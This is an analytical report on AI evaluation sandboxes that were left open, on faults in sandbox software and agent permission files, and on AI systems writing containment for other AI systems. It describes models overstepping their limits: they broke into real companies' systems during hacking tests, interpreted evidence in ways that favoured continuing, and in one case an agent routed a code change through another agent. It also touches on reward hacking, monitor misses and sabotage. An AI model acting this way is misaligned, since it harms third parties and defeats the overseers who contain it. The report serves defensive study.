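| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The fictional target had the same name as a real company's website | Bulk download of user data, deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Instructions in the fictional network named a software package that did not exist | A malicious package ran on 15 real systems; access to a security company's database |
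| Internal research model | 1 | It could not reach the fictional target | Break-in at one company, until the model concluded that the target was real |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It could not abort its task | Break-ins at third parties |

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until Anthropic's review began on July 23. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach that month had not noticed the break-ins either. Like most over-permissive errors, this one did not disrupt ordinary work. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that in the test with the duplicated name, the vast majority of runs stayed inside the simulation, and models usually strayed outside it only after hundreds of steps. The logs were also hard to search because a test of hacking ability fills them with suspicious activity.

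Break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Runs misconfigured with an open connection could have been far more common, because a break-in also required a model that looked outside and a real system it could enter.

A negative test could have found the fault before the first run by requesting an outside website from inside the sandbox. A successful request would have shown that the sandbox was open. Anthropic lists validating all internet paths among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. The test would have to run from every machine the model can get into, because a test from the starting machine alone could miss a connection elsewhere in the simulated network.

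### How the connection came to be open

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular says the access was unintentional, but adds that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. Whether to open the connection was therefore a separate decision for each test. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and agree on it with its customers.

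In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). He also mentioned time pressure. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation with thousands of runs.

If Lahav's description is accurate, the error resembles the missing final `drop` in the one-service sandbox. The owner's intention was written in the prompt, which stated that there was no internet access. Comparing that statement with what the network allowed would have revealed the error.

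The companies' accounts differ on how many test scenarios had the fault. Irregular traces it to a single scenario, while Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. If Anthropic is right, the cause may have been a setting that several scenarios shared, or the same omission made several times.

The fault affected other companies' models too. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website in an Irregular test after receiving the same false assurance about internet access. Meta reported a break-in during a test in early July, in which its model changed a website's database. Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular then said the breaches involving all four companies were part of the same issue. They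 are therefore closer to one configuration failure than to four independent ones, which matters when estimating how often sandboxes fail.

None of these companies appears to have said whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty network configuration. Irregular mentions "human oversight" only to explain why nobody noticed that the fictional company's name matched a real domain. The incidents therefore show the possible consequences of such an error, but not whether AI-written configurations make these errors more or less common.

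### A connection left open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident that did not involve a misconfiguration. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took out-of-scope actions that affected real people and organisations.

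Nine in 43 is 21%, thousands of times the rate in Anthropic's first review. The tasks and models differed, so the two figures do not measure the same thing, but the gap is a reason not to treat "one in 23,500" as the chance that a model will misuse an open connection.

The institute also noticed the problem much sooner. OpenAI, whose model GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the institute's tests, reports that the evaluation began on July 25 and that security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28. The institute contained the activity within about an hour. Network traffic monitoring works even when the configuration is wrong, so it could also have exposed the open connection in Irregular's environment.

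### Reliance on a single layer

At the end of August, Anthropic concluded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its earlier security work had paid too little attention to evaluations, especially those run by other companies.

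Anthropic now asks partners that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow these rules:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection goes to the service that runs the model, and the access keys for that service stay outside the sandbox.
- The partner verifies this configuration before every evaluation. The checks include having the model itself look for a way out, under close supervision.
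- The partner confirms that the task has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its target tends to look elsewhere.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed, and phrases limits as instructions.
- A monitor follows the run and stops it if the model leaves the permitted scope.

The first rule describes the same kind of sandbox as the one-service example.

The old prompts included the statement "You do not have internet access," which is false when the configuration is wrong, and a model that believes it may mistake real systems for simulated ones. Under the rule about phrasing, prompts instead use the instruction "You should not access the internet," which still applies if the connection is open.

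A better prompt would probably have helped some models more than others. Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised it. Claude Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the signs of a real internet connection became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the UK tests, models still acted outside the range even though the prompt named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not.

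When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the transcripts, those that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on that reasoning, they wrongly classified the environment as simulated. Network connection logs are less prone to this error because they record connections to outside addresses regardless of the model's reasoning.

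In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't act as their developers intend. By September, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been closed as intended.

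The causes have not yet been independently confirmed, and what is known about them comes mainly from the companies involved. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access for risk assessments, whose results METR will publish. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings on the incidents. Its October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies solely on a report by Anthropic and is not the result of that investigation.

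### Other faults in Anthropic's environments

After the July disclosure, Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts from recent internal tests of unreleased models. In tests that used its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking out of the sandbox to reach something outside. It did find that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, none of which led to a breach of outside systems. The open connection at Irregular was therefore not the only misconfiguration around Anthropic's models. Anthropic does not describe the others or say how many there were, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

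An earlier review covered Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments, in which a model is trained by attempting tasks and receiving a reward when a program judges the result a success. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing these environments faster than it could check them. In April, before anyone had discovered the incidents, it froze all changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that ran them.

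During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. The problems included misconfigurations, broken tasks and opportunities for reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task). Anthropic does not break the figure down, so the share with a faulty security setting could be much smaller than 10%.

One fault that helped prompt the freeze affected training without opening any connection. Anthropic found that several misconfigurations had caused some training runs to reward or penalise models for their written reasoning. The company tries to avoid such training because it could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

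Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

### Two faults in sandbox software

A correct configuration can still fail if the software that enforces it is faulty. Two coding-agent sandboxes had faults, since fixed, that could give the agent more access than the owner intended.

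The first case was in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for use on a person's own computer. Its sandbox should let the agent change files only in the folder where the user started the session. But the model also specifies a working folder for its commands, and versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could treat that folder as the boundary instead, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*. If Ana starts Codex in `/home/ana/shop` and the model specifies `/home/ana` as its working folder, even by mistake, the sandbox could let the agent change everything in her home folder.

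Codex version 0.39.0 bases the sandbox boundary on the folder where the user started the session. A sandbox should take its limits from a source that the confined program cannot influence. Likewise, a confined agent should not be able to edit its firewall rules. The fault in Codex did not affect its separate block on network access, which illustrates the value of enforcing different limits independently.

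Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime restricts a program's access to files and the network, and lets an owner list the internet domains that the program may contact. Tenable's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) describes how versions before 0.0.16 did not properly enforce the network limit if the policy contained no allowed domains. An owner who allowed no domains could therefore get a more open sandbox than one who allowed a single domain.

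Software can easily treat "nothing is allowed" as "no limit has been set", for example if it switches on a filter only when the list of allowed domains has an entry. A safer design blocks all access when the list is empty or missing and requires an explicit setting for unrestricted access. Tests also have to cover the empty list, because a test with one allowed and one forbidden domain could pass even when an empty list fails to block anything.

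The published severity scores are little help in judging this fault. Tenable lists a score of 10 out of 10 under version 3 of the standard scoring system and 1.8 under version 4. The first is based on an attacker who works over the network without privileges, and the second on one with local access and high privileges. An owner who relies on the tool as the only barrier around an untrusted agent mainly needs to know that the barrier could be missing.

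Neither advisory attributes the faulty code to an AI. In Codex, the model supplied the value that moved the boundary, but the error was in the sandbox software, which trusted that value.

### Permissions in coding agents' files

Many owners of coding agents set limits in files stored with their projects. These files can list commands the agent may run without asking, or outside tools it may start. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined such files in 3,171 public GitHub projects in September 2026. Of these, 2,660 were setups that combined several components, and 511 were collections of skills, which are reusable instructions and scripts for agents.

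The scan looked for three kinds of security exposure. The last column counts only setups that contain the kind of component in which the exposure can occur:

| Exposure | Setups | Share of all setups | Share of setups with the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside tool with no fixed version | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| Broad permission to run commands, in the settings | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% |
| Broad permission to use tools, in a skill | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% |
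| At least one of the three | 409 | 15.4% | |

The most common exposure is a file that names a tool without fixing its version, so the agent may later download and run a version that the owner has never examined. This is not an over-permissive rule in the sense used so far. The other two exposures are closer to the errors in access policies, and 165 setups (6.2%) had at least one of them. For example, the entry `Bash(python:*)` approves any Python program in advance, including one that could delete files or send data elsewhere, unless a sandbox or another rule prevents it.

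A broad permission may be intentional and reasonable. An owner might let an agent run any command inside a sealed container, where asking for approval would add little protection. Kapner and colleagues counted the settings in the files and did not run the agents, so the study does not show how many of the 409 setups were unsafe. The sample also favoured projects that advertise their use of AI agents, and the shares may differ in private companies.

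The scanner initially treated broad approval of `find`, a program that searches for files, as approval to run any command, because `find` can start other programs. But Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, excludes that use from the approval. A second program written to check the scanner contained the same mistake, and correcting it removed 62 findings. One of the researchers reviewed the classifications by hand and agreed with 93.3% of them, but with only 70.7% of those that had required a language model. Nobody checked how many exposures the scanner had missed.

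Kapner and colleagues did not study who wrote the files, so the 15.4% may include both projects with permissions that an agent wrote for itself and projects with only human work.

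## When AI systems write the isolation for other AI systems

AI tools already help build isolation for AI agents, so the mistakes that models make in other configurations can also occur in that isolation. A statement from the model that configured a sandbox is therefore weak evidence that the sandbox is closed, and so is a review by a similar model. Some steps of this argument have much better evidence than others.

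### How far this already happens

*Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) presents KVM-Agent, open-source software that sets up a virtual machine for coding agents. The agents have administrator rights inside the virtual machine, while the user's other files and main accounts stay outside it. The acknowledgment credits ChatGPT, Codex, Claude Code, OpenCode and Kimi-K3 with help on both the software and the paper. KVM-Agent installs Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode inside the virtual machine by default, so these three tools helped build a sandbox that they also run in. Nagashima is now using KVM-Agent to develop its next version. He does not specify which parts of the software the tools wrote or whether those parts include the network rules.

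Models also draft the rules that restrict agents. In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 propose rules on which actions an agent may take with tools such as email and banking software. A solver checks the rules against fixed safety conditions, and administrators confirm the result. Ordinary software then applies the rules to each action, but a model still supplies some of the facts the rules depend on, such as whether an address came from the user or from an untrusted email.

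In *PACE*, Samdaliri and Yao propose a similar arrangement for firewalls, in which a model writes rules in response to suspicious traffic and a verifier checks them before they take effect. But systems that translate plain language into formal policies typically use a model's output without validating it, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities.

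Claude writes about 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's codebase, according to *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* by Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security. Anthropic also reports that automated review covers changes to infrastructure code before they merge. Claude probably writes some of the company's isolation code, but Anthropic has not published what share of that code, or of infrastructure code in general, Claude writes.

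Some Anthropic codebases require human approval for every change, and people check a sample of the automated approvals elsewhere. Clinton estimates that the current automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is not a general detection rate, because those bugs had already passed earlier checks and were probably harder to find than most.

### The argument

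The case against relying on the author's assurance has four premises:

1. Models sometimes write configurations that allow more than the owner requested.
2. Ordinary use does not reveal these errors.
3. A contained agent may try many routes over many runs, including routes that ordinary use never touches.
4. An AI reviewer may miss what an AI author missed.

If all four are true, a sandbox can be open even though its author and reviewer both consider it closed and everything inside it works. This can happen with a low error rate and a model that has no bad intentions.

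### Errors that allow too much

Earlier results support the first premise, but they don't give an error rate for sandbox configurations. Models have omitted the condition that patients may see only their own records, written a system-call filter that still allowed new processes, and written roles that could read every stored password instead of one. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 got most of their access policies at least partly wrong, but the published averages don't show how many of those policies allowed too much access.

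Models can also write rules that are much too restrictive. When Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov's rules on tasks other than those used to develop them, no attacks succeeded, but an agent completed only 10% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 77% without any rules. The rules were safe because they blocked almost everything. Someone who needs the agent to work might loosen them, and the loosened version would need the same checks as the original.

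The agent completed 60% of the tasks under rules developed on those same tasks. About two of 280 attacks succeeded, compared with 24 without rules. The attacks were instructions planted in emails, web pages and other material the agent read, so the results don't show how well the rules would hold against an agent that looked for a way out on its own.

A mathematical check can also miss permissive errors if its conditions don't cover them. PACE's verifier checks five conditions: the rules must not block an essential service or contradict each other, every packet must get exactly one decision, evaluation must end, and the system must be able to return to an earlier state. A firewall that allows all traffic can meet all five. A separate filter is supposed to reject rules that are too permissive, but Samdaliri and Yao explain it with examples of rules that block too much.

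Their sample rules for a web server use iptables, an older Linux tool that filters only IPv4 traffic, so by themselves the rules leave all IPv6 traffic unfiltered.

### What ordinary use reveals

The second premise has the best support. The open connection in Irregular's environments went unnoticed for about six months, and a missing final `drop` causes no error message. Other protections can also fail unnoticed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant only for internal use disabled the blocking of harmful biological content in contractors' chats. The chats continued to work, but the setting also disabled logging, so the flagged messages never reached a reviewer.

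A configuration can do exactly what its owner specified and still allow too much. *How we contain Claude across products* describes such a case in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Its sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, which the agent needs in order to run. Someone outside the company showed that a malicious file could give Claude hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude then uploaded the user's files to that account through the permitted connection.

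The sandbox that can reach only one service has the same weakness, because its firewall cannot distinguish between accounts at that service. Anthropic recommends treating permission to reach an address as permission to use every function of the service there. It fixed the problem with a filter that passes only requests carrying the sandbox's own access token.

### Many attempts at an opening

An agent can look for unusual ways to complete a task without being malicious. At Anthropic, an agent that investigates incidents had permission to read logs, write documents and post in company channels, but not to change code. After a model upgrade, Clinton reports, it messaged another Claude agent that could write code and asked it to push a fix. A human reviewer stopped the change. Every permission was set as intended, but the permission to post messages gave the agent an indirect way to change code.

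The risk also grows with the number of runs. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an agent finds and uses an opening in its sandbox in one run out of 1,000. The chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, over 1,000 independent runs, and more than 99% over 5,000. Anthropic notes that cybersecurity evaluations run many thousands of times and reward persistence in getting around obstacles.

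This premise is weaker for everyday work, because an agent that corrects spelling in documentation has little reason to test the network. Even in Irregular's security tests, the vast majority of runs with the duplicated company name stayed inside the simulation.

### Do authors and reviewers share their errors?

Researchers have to compare individual failures to tell whether models make the same errors. Similar error rates, such as the narrow range that Shaw found across 12 model configurations, are not enough, because two models that each fail 10 tasks out of 100 may fail the same 10 or have none in common.

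*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measures how often programs written by 12 models for 224 programming problems fail the same tests. If two programs each fail 10 of 100 tests and their failures are unrelated, they should share about 10 × 10 / 100 = 1 failure. Programs by different models shared far more failures than this calculation predicts, and programs by the same model shared even more. Some of the overlap may arise because certain tests are hard for any author, but even then, a check by a second model is less useful than its error rate suggests.

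Combining five programs by majority vote raised the average share of problems solved completely from 0.88 to 0.91. Voting among three or five programs achieved a little over 40% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when the same model wrote all the programs.

Human programmers also make shared errors. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program, and their versions often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

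Ambiguity probably causes shared errors in sandboxes too. If the owner asks for "no outside access", an author and a reviewer could both assume that the company's internal network is allowed. A better reviewer might still miss this, because the owner did not specify whether the internal network counts as outside.

Voting still helped in that experiment, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three. Review can do better than voting in one respect, because a single correct alarm can stop a faulty file without majority support.

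There is less direct evidence on reviewers. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) returned 89 programs with mathematically proven flaws to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 as vulnerable. So a model can often find its own mistakes when asked, as Li and colleagues also found for infrastructure code. But the test included no safe programs, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored perfectly. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind the analysis tool.

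In the study's main test, all seven models also wrote programs that reserved memory for a list without checking whether its size was too large for the computer to represent. Five of the models came from different companies, so a reviewing model from another company may still make the same mistake.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviewers of 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written, with 150 errors planted in them:

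| Two reviews of each piece | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Both by the author's model, in new sessions | 42.7% |
| One by the author's model, one by GPT-5.4 | 56.7% |

The mixed pair was significantly better, but not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement could come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A small model from another company was no better than the author's model.

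Planted errors also cannot settle the fourth premise, because a model's blind spots matter most for the errors it makes itself. The same reviewers could do better or worse on Claude's own mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that shared errors will remain a problem as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to Song's summary, compared with the third expected from random guessing. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. More accurate models make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors may be common to all of them.

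These results conflict with Clinton's statement that giving each of Anthropic's review agents a narrow task keeps them from sharing biases and blind spots. Separate tasks probably reduce the overlap, but Clinton gives no measurement and does not say that the agents run on different models. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI agents can replace human reviewers, accepts that a model family may miss the kinds of vulnerability it tends to write. The paper recommends requiring several agents, potentially based on different models, to agree before a change goes through.

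The evidence therefore supports the fourth premise well for program code in general, but there seems to be no published test of whether AI reviewers miss the same over-permissive errors that AI authors make in sandbox configurations.

### What a blind spot costs

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that a model writes configurations for 1,000 environments and leaves 1% of them open, which makes 10. The table gives the average number still open after different checks:

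| Check | Still open |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| A reviewer that catches 90% of all faults | 1 |
| A reviewer that cannot see half of the faults and catches 90% of the rest | 5.5 |
| Two such reviewers with the same blind spot | 5.05 |
| One such reviewer, then a connection test that catches 90% of all faults | 0.55 |

In the third row, five faults are invisible to the reviewer and 10% of the other five get through, which adds 0.5. With *N* environments, a fault rate *f*, an invisible share *s* and a catch rate *c* for visible faults, the number still open is:

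*N* × *f* × [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)]

The second reviewer removes fewer than 0.5 faulty environments on average, because it can catch only the 0.5 that the first reviewer could have caught but missed. A connection test removes about five, as long as it doesn't depend on what the reviewer can see.

The reviewer in the third row catches only 45% of the author's faults. Its owner might believe the rate is 90% if that figure was measured on planted errors or another author's mistakes. A rate measured on a representative sample of this author's faults would already reflect the blind spot.

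The example also assumes that faults occur independently. If all 1,000 environments come from one template that has a 1% chance of being open, the average number of open environments is still 10, but there is a 99% chance that none are open and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are. The break-ins at four AI companies in 2026, which Irregular traced to the same issue, were closer to this case of a single shared fault.

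### People, newer models and automated attackers

People misconfigure systems too. Nearly half of the public AWS Lambda applications described earlier had more permissions than they needed. Human reviewers at Anthropic also dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and suspects that they paid less attention as the requests accumulated.

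This is a good argument against handing the work back to people, but it is not a reason to trust a configuration on its author's word, whether the author is a model or a person. One difference is that an engineer's bad habit affects the systems that engineer works on, while a widely used model can repeat the same mistake for thousands of customers.

Newer models may also make fewer mistakes, and the strongest models of December 2026 probably do. But a lower fault rate reduces the number of open environments only if use grows more slowly than the rate falls. At a fault rate of 0.1%, 10,000 environments still include 10 open ones. The contained models are improving too. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to block.

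The best reply is that models can attack the sandboxes they are going to run in. Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview. It now asks its evaluation partners to do the following before they begin:

1. The model reads the configuration and looks for weaknesses.
2. It tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
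3. People supervise the attempt closely. The test takes place without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.
4. The partner ideally repeats this at length, because the evaluation itself may involve thousands of runs.

Having a model try to escape the sandbox is much better than asking it whether a configuration file looks safe. A successful escape proves that there is an opening, whatever the tester believes about the configuration. Shared blind spots also matter less, because if the tester and the contained agent are the same model, an opening that one cannot find may be hard for the other to find too.

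A failed attempt to escape the sandbox proves less than a successful one, because the agent may get thousands more attempts than the tester did, or a different task may lead it to try something new. A stronger model may also run in the same sandbox later. Anthropic does not report how many openings its models have found or missed, so the value of the method is hard to estimate.

### Deliberate sabotage

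Everything so far concerns unintentional mistakes. A model that deliberately left an opening for itself or another model would be a separate problem that needs its own evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report assesses risks including backdoors in code and sabotage of safety research, but this does not mean that either has happened.

If this premise were true, the arithmetic above would be too optimistic, because a saboteur would choose faults that it expected the checks to miss. Tests would need to include cases that the model that wrote the configuration had not seen, and a failed escape attempt by the same model would be very weak evidence that the isolation works. The safeguards below help against both mistakes and sabotage, but someone other than that model would have to control more of them.

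### What should not depend on the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing limits outside it. Those limits depend on a small set of parts that have to work correctly, including the sandbox and its policy. If a model writes the policy, one of those parts comes from an untrusted component. The model can still write much of the policy, but five things should not depend on its judgement.

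The permitted addresses, accounts and folders should come from a list the owner has approved. In the network tests described earlier, an agent replaced the requested addresses with its own numbering scheme, and an automatic check of names and rule counts could not detect swapped destinations. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using an ordinary compiler to generate Kubernetes network policies and sandbox settings from one source file. This keeps the generated files consistent with each other, but a wrong address in the source would be copied into all of them.

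A model could still be allowed to tighten the limits. Progent, an earlier system that Zhang and colleagues describe, uses a solver to check whether a change to an agent's permissions narrows or expands them. An owner could accept narrower permissions automatically and require approval for broader ones. No study cited here has measured how many errors this would prevent.

With default deny, a forgotten rule tends to cause a visible failure. In the Rego experiment, default deny could also keep an action blocked where the model had omitted the deny rule. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. There is no direct comparison of AI-written sandboxes with and without this default, so the case for it rests mostly on how firewalls work.

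Denying network access by default can block the software downloads that coding agents need, so KVM-Agent leaves the internet open. That may be reasonable for a research group whose code is not confidential, but it would be a poor choice for a model undergoing hacking tests.

Ordinary software should try forbidden connections from inside the sandbox, and somebody other than the configuration's author should choose which ones to try. One developer in the system-call experiment found through such a negative test that the filter was not switched on. The tests have to match the specific prohibition, since the AI-written Rego policies passed nearly all of their tests despite missing conditions. The tests should be repeated before each run to catch changes made after deployment.

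The list should include indirect routes. For the one-service sandbox, one test would send the permitted service a request with another account's key, and that request should fail. Another would try any shared service that can fetch things for the agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that in the OpenAI incident of July 2026, agents used a shared software-package service to make internet requests and to communicate between sandboxes. Testing only direct connections would have missed this. It is unknown how many open sandboxes such tests would catch in practice.

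Isolation needs a configuration that the contained system cannot edit, because a system that can edit its own limits can remove them. Several cases confirm this. KVM-Agent's firewall, for example, runs inside the virtual machine, where the agent is an administrator and can remove it. Nagashima acknowledges this and advises anyone who needs network limits that survive a full compromise to enforce them from outside the virtual machine. Tests of those outside controls under a full compromise are still future work.

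Settings files can cause the same problem. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and those settings could contain commands that ran immediately. Anthropic has since changed it to wait for the user's answer. The incident-response agent that messaged a colleague shows that the restriction has to cover other agents too, because a firewall does not really confine an agent that can ask another agent to edit it.

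**A second layer of a different kind**

If two layers each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail in one case out of 10,000. The research on shared errors gives good reason to doubt that the failures are independent when one model writes both layers from one request. If the same misunderstanding causes half of each layer's failures, both fail in about one case out of 200.

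The second layer should therefore work differently. For example, a monitor outside the sandbox could record network connections and stop the run when one goes to an unexpected address. Traffic monitoring exposed the incident at the UK AI Security Institute. Established components are also better than new ones. In Anthropic's products, widely used isolation software has been dependable, and the part that failed was a network filter the company built itself.
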